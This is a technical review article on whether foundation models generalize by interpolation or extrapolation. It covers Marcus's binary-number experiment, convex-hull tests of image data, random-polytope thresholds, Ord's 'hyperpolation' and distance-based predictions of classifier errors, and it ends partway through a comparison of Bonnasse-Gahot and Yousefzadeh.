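# Interpolation versus extrapolation as a description of how foundation models generalize

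## What interpolation and extrapolation mean, and what is in dispute

Interpolation means estimating a value that lies between known values, and extrapolation means estimating one that lies beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites early definitions by Kolmogorov in 1941 and Wiener in 1949. Both wrote about time series, where extrapolation meant predicting the future of a process from its past, and interpolation meant filling in the moments between observations. Machine learning researchers adopted both words to describe how a model handles inputs that were absent from its training data. They now disagree about which word fits foundation models, which are trained once on very broad data and then used, with or without adaptation, for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind.

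The disagreement matters in practice because, before a hospital or a bank deploys a model, someone has to predict which inputs it will fail on and whether more training data would fix those failures. Freeborn (2026) writes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a model that is accurate only within the narrow range of its training data may fail catastrophically in a new setting.

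Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on broad data, before any adaptation. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, as when a model whose pretraining data end in one year is used on the next year's tax forms. How much a shift matters depends on coverage, which is how densely the training data fill the region around an input. That region must be defined in a particular space, which can be the space of raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image, or the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent inputs internally. Two photographs of the same dog can be far apart pixel by pixel and close together as embeddings.

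### Marcus's even and odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, reported training a small neural network on the identity function, f(x) = x, using even numbers written in binary. The network only had to return the digits it received. It did so for some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Marcus described the experiment again a quarter of a century later in Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*.

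The network in the 1998 paper had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, with one input and one output for each binary digit. It learned all 1,024 ten-digit patterns when Marcus trained it on the full set. After he trained it only on the even numbers, it responded to a row of ten ones with nine ones followed by a zero.

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) gives a training set of four binary numbers, each paired with itself: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 (10, 4, 14 and 0). The test number is 1111 (15). People who see the training examples answer 1111, but a neural network trained on them generally answered 1110.

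The cause lies in backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the strengths ("weights") of the connections between units after each example. For a connection into an output unit, the adjustment is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit,

where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Leave out the hidden layer to keep the arithmetic short, set the learning rate to 0.5, and suppose every output starts at 0.5. On the example 1010, the third output has a target of 1, so its error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The third input is on, with activation 1, and the weight between the two rises by 0.5 × 0.125 × 1 = 0.0625. The network has begun to copy the third digit. Now take the fourth input. Its activation is 0, so every weight leading out of it changes by exactly zero, on this example and on all the others, because every even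 number ends in 0. Meanwhile the fourth output has a target of 0 every time, and its error signal of −0.125 lowers the weights from whichever inputs are on. When 1111 arrives, the fourth input comes on for the first time. Its weights are still the random ones it started with, and they feed an output that training has pushed towards 0.

Nothing the network has learned about the other digits can help, since the equation for one output contains no term for the targets of the others. Adding a hidden layer does not solve the problem, because the weights from an input that is always off still never change, and each output still learns separately.

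The training data are consistent with the answer 1110 and with the rule "return x if x is even, and x − 1 if x is odd", which gives 14 for 15 and 6 for 7. Marcus calls the network's response a perfectly reasonable induction and objects only that people make a different one. Freeborn, retelling the experiment, describes the answers to odd numbers as nonsensical, but the errors followed a pattern. People assume that all the columns work alike. An assumption like this, that settles what the data don't determine, is called an inductive bias. A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, input features and training method.

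More even numbers would not have helped, and changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help either. Marcus also tried training the network first on identity for all ten digits, so that the last input unit was used often, and then on reversing strings, with even numbers only. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. The network needed odd numbers in the reversal task itself, as the run on all 1,024 patterns had shown.

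Changing the encoding would also have worked. Marcus points out that a network with a single input unit, whose activation level is the number itself, has only one weight to learn. If that weight settles at 1.0, the network copies every number, odd or even. With this encoding, 7 lies between the training numbers 4 and 10, 15 lies just past the largest training number, and the network gets both right. With a binary encoding, it gets both wrong, even though the training numbers are the same. Whether 7 is "between" the training numbers therefore depends on how the numbers are encoded.

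All this concerns very small networks from the 1990s, and the proof covers only designs in which each weight is updated independently of the others. Marcus says in Hoffmann's interview that today's many-layered networks still have the underlying problem, but that claim needs evidence from these much larger systems.

### The positions

Marcus concluded from the experiment that neural networks are good at interpolating functions and not very good at extrapolating them. In the interview with Hoffmann, he said that "these systems work pretty well" for anything in the training set or close to it, but that "they break down" far enough away from it.

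François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize, which uses puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, has held a similar view. In February 2024 he called large language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and wrote that they "work via memorization and interpolation" (collected in Willison, *10 posts tagged "francois-chollet"*). In the same remark he granted that the fitted curve can be tremendously useful for a known task that matches the training distribution. According to the publisher's summary of a chapter in his textbook (Manning, *Fundamentals of machine learning*), networks generalize by interpolating between points they have seen, so dense coverage matters more than a clever model. On a page that Fernandez Villaverde (2025) reproduces in lecture slides, the book attributes "extreme generalization" only to people, who achieve it through abstraction,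 logic and other mechanisms besides interpolation.

Chollet has since narrowed the claim. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. He speculated that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of reasoning before it answers, whereas a language model that answers in a single pass still struggles with novelty. The early-2024 interpolation account therefore applies to models that answer in a single pass, and only partly to models that reason at length first.

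Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun took the opposite side in their 2021 paper, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define the terms geometrically. A model interpolates when its input lies in the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolates when it does not. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and that sum to one. Ruis (2021), in a blog post with the same title, illustrates this with a square whose corners are the training points (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is in the hull because it is the average of the corners with a weight of one quarter each. The point (2.5, 2) is outside because no weighted average of ones and twos equals 2.5.

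Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about a hundred dimensions a new input almost never lies in the hull, since the amount of data needed to keep it there grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that "currently employed/deployed models are extrapolating" and, because those models perform well, at a superhuman level on some tasks, that extrapolation "is not an indicator of generalization performances". Their claim is that the standard definition counts nearly every new input as extrapolation, so it cannot separate the inputs a model will get right from those it will get wrong. The paper does not show that networks can cope with anything new, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. Balestriero and colleagues hope for a better definition.

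Other writers think the two words are too vague to settle much. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, his 1998 reply to Marcus, Elman wrote that the charge of failing at "generalizing outside the training space" was both "potentially quite damning" and "ambiguous". It could mean that a network fails on inputs described by a feature it has never met, as with the odd numbers. Elman thought this no more troubling than a person's inability to see infrared light. It could also mean that a network fails when a familiar item appears in a new role. Elman thought that would be serious, but he had a counterexample. He trained a network to predict the next word on a corpus of 1,000 artificial sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 5,000 training steps the network followed the raw statistics and did not expect "boy" in that position.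 After 10,000 it did, because "boy" had shared so many other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob".

Ruis suspects that much of the later dispute comes from people not defining what they are discussing. The philosopher Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, each in its own sense, because most predictions fall outside the hull but close to a latent manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions on which the data are supposed to lie. A more thorough sceptic would say that any real task is familiar in some respects and new in others, so anyone explaining a failure afterwards can blame whichever respect suits their theory. This objection is hard to answer in general, but it does not apply when someone names the respect in advance, as Marcus did with the last digit.

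### Three meanings of the word

The two camps disagree partly because they use "interpolation" in different senses. One is the hull sense just defined. In the other, looser sense, a model interpolates when its input is close to, or between, training examples in some stated space. The two senses can classify the same input differently. In Ruis's square, the centre is inside the hull but about 0.71 from the nearest training point, while the point (2.01, 1) is outside the hull but only 0.01 from a training point. These distances would help predict which of the two points a model would get right, but the hull test doesn't measure them.

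Marcus defined a "training space" that contains an input if each of the input's feature values, here each digit in its place, appeared somewhere in training. He called generalization inside that space interpolation and generalization outside it extrapolation, and said that he was speaking informally. He did not use the hull sense, so the 2021 result does not refute him. Every binary string lies outside the hull of all the others, as Balestriero and colleagues note of the corners of a hypercube, because an average of zeros and ones equals 0 or 1 only if all the digits averaged are the same. In the hull sense, both the new even numbers that Marcus's network got right and the odd numbers were therefore extrapolation.

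Suppose a four-digit network has trained on seven of the eight even numbers, all except 0110.

| New input | In the hull of the training data? | Every digit value seen in training? | Digits that differ from the nearest training number | What Marcus's results lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | No | Yes | 1 | The network can succeed |
| 1111 (15) | No | No | 1 | The last digit comes back as 0 |

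Neither the hull test nor closeness, measured by the number of differing digits, distinguishes the two inputs. This is a problem for anyone who says only that networks work "near" their data. Marcus's rule does separate the inputs, but it does not guarantee success inside the training space. For example, the first and third digits always agree in his short table of four numbers. If a network trained on that table is given 0110, its training data include every digit value in the number but do not determine whether the third output should match the third input or the first.

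"Interpolation" has another meaning in learning theory, unrelated to where a new input lies. A model is in the "interpolation regime" when it has zero error on its training data, so that its curve passes through every training point. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with the hull sense. A model with zero training error can perform well or badly on new examples. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted random labels perfectly, which left them nothing to generalize from, while networks of the same design generalized well when the labels were real. The dispute over foundation models is about new inputs, not training error.

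Someone who must approve or reject a model needs a description of how models generalize that lets them predict which inputs will fail, and by how much. For a foundation model, they will usually be predicting a drop in success rate, say from nine answers in ten to six. They can predict the errors of Marcus's network exactly, because it will get all 512 odd ten-digit binary numbers wrong, and each answer will be too small by one.

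## Testing whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the data

A computer can check exactly whether an input lies in the convex hull of the training data. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) write the check as a linear program, in which a solver looks for weights on the training points that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and the weighted sum of the points must equal the input in every variable. If no such weights exist, the input is outside the hull.

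Suppose a model predicts house prices from the number of rooms and the age in decades, and has trained on three houses: A (2 rooms, 1 decade), B (6 rooms, 1 decade) and C (2 rooms, 5 decades). A new house has 3 rooms and is 2 decades old. To express it as a weighted average of A, B and C, the weights a, b and c must satisfy a + b + c = 1, 2a + 6b + 2c = 3 for the rooms, and a + b + 5c = 2 for the decades. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves 4b = 1, and subtracting the first from the third leaves 4c = 1. So b and c are 0.25 and a is 0.5. None of the weights is negative, so the new house is inside the convex hull.

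A house with 5 rooms that is 4 decades old is outside the hull, because the same steps give b = c = 0.75 and therefore a = −0.5. Its room count and age are each within the range of the training data, so checking each variable separately would not reveal that the combination of large and old is new. Adding a fourth training house with 6 rooms and an age of 5 decades would bring this house inside, because it equals three quarters of the new house plus one quarter of A.

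A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its variables is higher than the same sum for every training point, so finding one such sum proves that the point is outside. For example, rooms plus decades comes to 3, 7 and 7 for the three training houses and 9 for the large old house, so the large old house is outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tests images this way, by looking for a flat boundary with the new image on one side and all the training images on the other. Each extra variable adds weighted sums on which a new input can exceed every training point, which is why it becomes so hard for an input to lie inside the hull in high dimensions.

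### Few variables and many points

The test is most useful when there are few variables and many training points. An insurer that prices policies on five variables, using 100,000 past claims, could test every application and send those outside the hull to a human underwriter. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 public classification datasets, with between 47 and 44,819 samples and between 2 and 3,758 variables, and concluded that whether a point lies inside or outside the hull was relevant to judging how well a model generalizes. They also warned that a point just outside the hull, close to several training points, can be easier to predict than a point inside it where the data are sparse.

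The test is uninformative when the variables outnumber the training points. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and n points span a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions. In a study with 200 patients and 20,000 gene measurements per patient, the hull has at most 199 dimensions, and a new patient would have to lie exactly in that space to count as inside. If the measurements are continuous, the probability of this is zero, even for a typical patient. Barbiero and colleagues call the computation "ultimately useless" in such cases.

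Image datasets usually have more points than variables. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, or about sixteen images per variable. Only running the test can show whether that is enough for a new image to lie inside the convex hull of the training images.

### Images and their embeddings

Balestriero and colleagues ran the test on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (about a million photographs), keeping only some of each image's dimensions at a time. This shortcut is safe because dropping dimensions cannot make the test harder to pass. If a set of weights reproduces every pixel of an image, the same weights reproduce any selection or average of those pixels. The share of test images inside the hull at 30 dimensions is therefore at least as high as the share at 3,000.

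Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun reduced images to at most 147 dimensions, either by keeping a central patch or by smoothing and shrinking the whole picture. This is 19% of the dimensions of an MNIST image, 5% for CIFAR and less than 1% for ImageNet. In all three datasets, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially as dimensions were added, and it was negligible well before the full image size. Yousefzadeh tested complete images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found every test image outside the hull.

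One possible objection is that a network works with its own embeddings rather than pixels, and that test images could lie inside the hull of those embeddings. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. They compared a version pretrained on ImageNet with an untrained version with random weights, and with random mixtures of the pixels. From each set of 512 numbers, they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

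| Dataset | Embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random mixtures of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Untrained ResNet18 | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | Pretrained ResNet18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | Random mixtures of pixels | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | Untrained ResNet18 | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Pretrained ResNet18 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random mixtures of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
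| ImageNet | Untrained ResNet18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained ResNet18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With pretrained features, the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull falls from 90% to 26% to 1% as more features are included. By the ceiling argument, at most about 1% can be inside when all 512 are used. Training did not bring the test images into the hull either. On CIFAR and ImageNet, fewer images are inside with 30 trained features than with 30 random mixtures of pixels. MNIST shows the opposite, but its 14% has an uncertainty of 12 points. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 itself, Yousefzadeh found that every test image was outside the hull, even in the last 64-dimensional layer before classification.

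These measurements were made in 2021 on image classifiers far smaller than current foundation models. A larger training set encloses more inputs, so the results carry over to foundation models only if enclosing new inputs would take far more points than any training set contains. Establishing that requires a mathematical argument.

Researchers often look at their data using two-dimensional maps of embeddings, but these maps don't help in judging whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the data. Balestriero and colleagues took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. In every plot, many of the corners appeared to be surrounded by others.

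### Curved data and flat spaces

Photographs do not vary in 3,072 independent ways. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to say where an image lies on the latent manifold, is much smaller, but it does not determine whether a new image falls inside the convex hull of the data. Consider a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number, the angle, fixes a point on it. Any weighted average of different points on the circle lies inside the circle, not on it. A new point on the circle is therefore outside the hull of any number of others, unless it exactly repeats one of them.

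If the data lie on a straight line instead, the intrinsic dimension is again 1, but a new point on the line is inside the hull once there is a training point on each side of it. The line and the circle differ in the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains them. It is 1 for the line, no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space has, and 2 for the circle.

Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data, using 500,000 trials. When they drew points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution confined to a flat four-dimensional space, the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull did not depend on how many dimensions they added around that space. They also drew points from a bent one-dimensional curve that spread into every available dimension, and reported that the number needed rose exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing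 the curve. They use this to explain why the share of images inside the hull fell at different speeds for the three image datasets. For a given number of pixels, ImageNet images lie close to a flat space with the fewest dimensions, followed by CIFAR and then MNIST.

Measuring distance along the curve changes the space in which the test takes place, and so does first finding features that flatten the curve. Many people would suggest one of these changes, but either would need its own evidence.

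### How many training points it would take

Balestriero and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N training points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. They attribute this to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, but that paper is instead about how many points one can draw before at least one lies inside the hull of the others. Bárány and Füredi proved that with slightly fewer than 2^(d/2) random points, almost certainly no point lies inside the hull of the others, and that with somewhat more, at least one almost certainly does.

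Birthdays show a similar difference. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two of them share a birthday is about 50%, but the chance that a newcomer shares a birthday with one of them is only about 6%. The group would need 253 people for the newcomer's chance to reach about 50%.

The number of corners does determine the chance that a new point is outside, but by way of an average. Draw N training points and one new point from the same distribution. The new point is outside the hull of the training points exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1. It has no special place among the N + 1 points, so its chance of being a corner is the same as anyone's, and

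chance that a new point is outside = expected number of corners among N + 1 points / (N + 1).

*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) derives this relation, known as Efron's identity. It is easy to check on a line, where any set of points has two corners. A tenth point therefore has a 2/10 chance of falling outside the hull of nine training points.

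Both questions have exact answers for four random points in a square. By a formula of Valtr's that Balestriero and colleagues quote elsewhere in their paper, the chance that all four are corners of their convex hull is (20/24)², or 25/36. Otherwise, one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, which has a chance of 11/36, or about 31%. Each point is equally likely to be the inner one, so the chance that a new point falls inside the triangle of three training points is a quarter of that, under 8%, and the chance that it falls outside is about 92%. Mixing up the two questions gives an answer four times too high with four points, and can give one trillions of times too high with trillions of points.

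When points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a standard argument bounds the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of the training data. Suppose the ball has radius 1, and each training point has a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that point. These smaller balls cover the whole hull. (If p is a weighted average of training points x, then the same weighted average of p·(x − p) is zero, so p·(x − p) ≥ 0 for at least one x, which means p lies in that x's small ball.) Each small ball has a radius of at most one half, and so at most 1/2^d of the volume of the full ball. The hull of N points therefore fills at most N/2^d of the ball, and a new point has at most that chance of landing inside. At d = 100, the theorem as printed calls for about 10^13 points, but with that many the chance is at most about one in 10^17.

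The bound also explains the figure in the 1988 result. Each of N points has a chance of at most about N/2^d of lying inside the hull of the others, so the expected number of such points is at most about N²/2^d, which is below one until N reaches 2^(d/2).

*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives the thresholds that do apply to a new point, for both the ball and Gaussian data. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, 1992) gives the threshold for points spread evenly through a solid cube. The last column of the table is calculated from these results, which hold only in the limit of many dimensions, so the figures at d = 100 are rough.

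| Training data and new point drawn from | Training points needed | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A ball, as Balestriero and colleagues print it | 2^(d/2)/d | 10^13 |
| A Gaussian distribution | e^(d/2) | 5 × 10^21 |
| A solid cube | 2.136^d | 10^33 |
| A ball, corrected | d^((d+1)/2) | 10^101 |

The conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew therefore still holds, and for the ball the required number of training points is 88 orders of magnitude larger than they thought. This number grows faster than exponentially with dimension because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. At d = 100, 63% of the volume is in the outermost hundredth of the radius. A new point will usually be near the surface too, and to enclose it the training set needs points even further out in nearly the same direction. A Gaussian distribution, by contrast, has no edge, so a large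 sample includes some points far enough out to enclose the others. For the ball, the chance that a new point is inside the hull also rises gradually as training points are added. By the sharper formula that Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi prove, this chance at d = 100 is 50% after about 10^93 training points and only 61% after 10^100.

Under the Gaussian threshold, N training points enclose new ones in up to about 2 ln N dimensions, or 28 for a million points and 60 for ten trillion. Each tenfold increase in data adds fewer than five dimensions. In the ResNet18 measurements on ImageNet, which has about a million training images, the share of new points inside the hull fell sharply between 10 and 20 dimensions, so if anything the formula overestimates the limit at this size. A foundation model's embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions. If their distribution is even roughly Gaussian,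 no training set will enclose new inputs drawn from the same distribution.

That last condition matters more than Balestriero and colleagues' claim about a hundred dimensions suggests. A more general theorem by Bonnet and colleagues covers training data that are more spread out than the inputs. If Gaussian training data are s times as wide as the inputs in every direction, the number of points needed falls to about e^(d/(2s²)). At d = 100, that is about 270,000 points for training data twice as wide as the inputs, compared with 5 × 10^21 for equally wide data.

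The hull account is strongest when the inputs vary much less than the training data, as they often do when people use foundation models on narrow tasks. Even then, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, the training data would have to be about twelve times as wide as the inputs in every direction for the inputs to lie inside the hull.

Whether a new input falls inside the hull can depend sharply on where it comes from. Dyer and colleagues also considered training points drawn only from the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and proved that the hull of about 1.213^d such points fills nearly the whole cube. At d = 100, that is about 240 million of the cube's 10^30 corners. A new input drawn at random from the solid cube would then almost certainly be inside the hull, but a corner not in the training set, such as a new string of binary digits, would be outside it, however many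 other corners the set included.

### A label that fits nearly every input

Hardly any test images lie inside the convex hull of the training set, so lying inside it cannot explain why image classifiers are accurate on test images. The measurements therefore contradict the claim that these networks succeed by interpolating, if "interpolation" means predicting within the hull.

The result is much less useful for predicting failures. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 out of 10,000 test images right, and all 10,000 are outside the hull. The label "extrapolation" applies to the successes and failures alike, so the hull test leaves the best estimate of the failure rate for any one image at 5%. Balestriero and colleagues accept this limitation.

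However, they go too far in calling it a misconception that performance falls as a model moves from interpolation to extrapolation. Testing that belief would have required a good number of full-size test images inside the hull, and they had almost none. Barbiero and colleagues included some datasets with few enough dimensions to have points both inside and outside the hull, and they hold that outside points are generally harder to predict. Both findings can be true, because being outside may well hurt a model in five dimensions, where few points are outside, but tell us nothing about its performance in five hundred, where all of them are.

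### Ord's third category

A finer label might do better. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the hull in two. Run the linear program again, but allow negative weights as long as they still sum to one. The points that pass form the smallest flat space containing the data. Ord keeps "interpolation" for points in the convex hull and "extrapolation" for points that are outside the hull but in the flat space, and he coins "hyperpolation" for points outside even the flat space. (The program as Barbiero and colleagues print it omits the condition that weights cannot be negative, so taken literally it tests for the flat space and not for the hull.)

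The large old house is a case of extrapolation, with weights of −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. If every training house had been one decade old, any older house would have been a case of hyperpolation, because the data would not vary in age.

Marcus's odd numbers belong in this third category. Every even binary number ends in 0, so any weighted sum of even numbers has 0 in the last place, and no odd number can be in the flat space. When the training data are the other seven four-digit even numbers, the held-out number 0110 is in that space. It equals 0100 + 0010 − 0000, with weights of 1, 1 and −1, so it counts as extrapolation. Ord's division therefore separates two inputs that neither the hull test nor closeness could tell apart. It also excludes a case that Marcus's own rule accepted. In Marcus's short table of four numbers, the first and third digits always agree, so they agree throughout the flat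 space, and 0110 is outside it.

A linear model, whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs, shows most clearly why the flat space matters. If the model fits the training data exactly, its output for 0110, which equals 0100 + 0010 − 0000, must be the same combination of its outputs for those three numbers, so it cannot get 0110 wrong. Outside the flat space, it can give any answer and still fit the data. Real networks are nonlinear, so they can also be wrong inside the flat space. But a model learns nothing from the training data about directions in which the data never vary, and anyone can look for such directions before deployment.

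Ord does not think that hyperpolation is hopeless. His main example is a set of measurements along a line that follow the formula cos(√(x² + 400)). Replacing the awkward constant 400 with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), which describes a circular ripple. The measurements are a slice of this ripple, 20 units from its centre. The full ripple is simpler than the slice, so someone who prefers simple explanations can guess the whole surface from data on a single line, although infinitely many other surfaces fit equally well. Their guess depends on an inductive bias, the preference for simplicity. The people who answered 1111 in Marcus's experiment also relied on an inductive bias, the assumption that all the columns work alike.

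Ord's division also has a weakness as a practical test, because it depends on variation being exactly zero. Adding a single odd number to the training set moves every odd number from hyperpolation to extrapolation. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just off the existing subspace would help a model much. If the data are photographs in which every pixel varies a little, and there are more images than pixels, the training set will normally span the entire space, in which case no test image counts as hyperpolation.

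The category also depends on what counts as one input. Ord's example is a system that turns a still photograph into a short video. Relative to the pixels of that one photograph, predicting the next second is hyperpolation, because all the known pixels come from a single moment. But the system has trained on many pairs of a first frame and what followed it, and Ord presumes that relative to those pairs it is mostly interpolating and extrapolating.

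### Distance from the hull

Measuring an input's distance from the hull gives more information than classifying it as inside or outside. Yousefzadeh measured this distance by searching for the weighted average of training images closest to each test image, using non-negative weights that sum to one. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, which is less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. The largest distance between two training images was 13,621. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels to destroy the pictures, the test images were again all outside the hull, but much further from it.

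The test images that networks classify well are therefore only moderately far outside the hull and come from the same collection as the training images, so this success is not evidence that networks work far from their data. Yousefzadeh distinguishes extrapolating moderately, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolating beyond that scope, and claims success only for the moderate kind. He points out that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. The hull test does not distinguish the digit from an ordinary CIFAR-10 test photograph, because both lie outside the hull.

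Distances to convex hulls can also help predict the correct label. Yousefzadeh reports earlier work with Furong Huang on MNIST, in which they described each image by 100 numbers from a wavelet transform, which breaks a picture into patterns of different sizes. They built one hull for each of the ten digits, and the distances from a test image to those hulls were enough to predict its label for more than 98.5% of the test set. They used no neural network, so the result does not show that the distances would predict a network's mistakes.

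## Choosing the features in which distance from the data is measured

François Chollet's account of generalization is compatible with the hull measurements because it doesn't define interpolation in pixel space. As Freeborn describes it, a network learns to unfold the latent manifold on which its data lie until it is flat enough for linear interpolation between neighbouring examples to give good answers. On this view, a model interpolates when a new input lies between training examples along the manifold, even if it lies outside their convex hull.

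Averaging the pixels of two cat photographs produces a double exposure with two faint cats, whereas a point halfway between them on the data manifold should be a single cat with an intermediate posture and colouring. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, found something close to this in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Yousefzadeh took two pictures that the network classifies as cats and searched for images whose learned features lay at successive steps from one to the other. Across these images, the first picture gradually morphed into the second. A pixel-by-pixel blend of the same two pictures followed a strongly curved path through the network's features.

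### Between neighbours on a curve

Whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data can depend on the features used to describe the points. For example, two training points lie at 0° and 60° on a circle of radius 1, and a new point lies at 30°. If each point is described by its angle, the new point is the average of the two training points, so it is inside their hull. In the plane, the training points are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and their average is (0.75, 0.43). The new point is at (0.87, 0.5), which is 0.13 outside the hull. With more data, this distance soon becomes negligible. With training points every 10°, a new point midway between two of them would be only 0.004 outside the hull in the plane.

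A network's own units can produce curves like this. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, gives the example of two artificial neurons that each respond most strongly to one preferred value. If the preferred values are 0 and 1 and the response is e^(−distance²), the input 0 produces responses of 1 and 0.37, the input 1 produces 0.37 and 1, and the input 0.5 produces 0.78 and 0.78. The average of the first two pairs is 0.68 and 0.68, so the responses to 0.5 lie outside the hull of the responses to 0 and 1, even though 0.5 lies between those inputs. Bonnasse-Gahot uses this to object to the 2021 measurements on ResNet18 embeddings, which treated the units as the axes of a flat space.

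### Compressing a network's last layer

To find a better space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then froze the networks and fitted an autoencoder to the activities of those 128 units, without using the labels. An autoencoder is a second network that passes its input through a narrow layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, and learns to rebuild the input on the other side. He fed the rebuilt activities into the frozen network's output layer and measured accuracy on the test images. If accuracy holds up, the narrow layer has kept the information needed for classification. On artificial data with a number of dimensions he had set, accuracy levelled off when the narrow layer had that number of units.

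The image networks kept their original accuracy with 8 dimensions, and sometimes with only 4. More accurate networks needed fewer. In those dimensions, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images, which counts as interpolation under the hull definition.

That last result is due in large part to the number of dimensions. By the Gaussian threshold in the previous section, 50,000 training points enclose new ones in up to about 22 dimensions, so most test images should be inside the hull at 8. At 16 dimensions, only about half were. The two measurements used the same classifier and differed only in the width of the autoencoder's narrow layer. Reducing every image to a single number would put practically all of them inside the hull but discard most of what distinguishes them.

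The small number of dimensions needed to preserve accuracy is more informative, but it is less surprising than it sounds for a ten-way classifier. The output layer computes ten weighted sums of the 128 activities, one for each class, and the network picks the class with the largest sum. That choice depends only on the differences between any one sum and the other nine, so nine well-chosen numbers would preserve every decision, however complicated the images are. A language model chooses its next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands, so no similarly low limit applies to it. So the success of 8 dimensions in these networks doesn't show that 8 would be enough for a current foundation model.

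The 16-dimensional case is more useful for predicting failures, because many test images fell inside the hull and many fell outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly from its distance to the nearest training image and whether it was inside the hull. Most of the model's predictive power came from distance. An image just outside the hull but close to a training image was more likely to be classified correctly than one inside the hull but far from every training image. Being inside the hull had no reliable effect across both datasets and both types of network. The effect of distance also had exceptions, but they came from the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. He found the same relation between distance and errors in the original 128 dimensions, without the autoencoder, and it was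 stronger in the better networks.

This agrees with what Chollet calls "local generalization", in which performance declines gradually with distance from the training examples, with no abrupt change at the edge of the hull. The evidence covers only a narrow kind of newness, because every test image came from the same collection as the training images. Some images far from the others may also be hard for people as well as networks. The autoencoder's few numbers can't be used to detect an input of an entirely different kind, because the encoder assigns such numbers to any input. The handwritten digit that a CIFAR-10 network may classify as a cat would also get coordinates in the compressed space, and they might well fall among those of the cats.

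### The same points, inside and outside

Bonnasse-Gahot and Yousefzadeh reached opposite conclusions about CIFAR-10, but their results don't contradict each other. Bonnasse-Gahot described the images with a few curved coordinates, while Yousefzadeh used a network's 64 learned features as straight coordinates.

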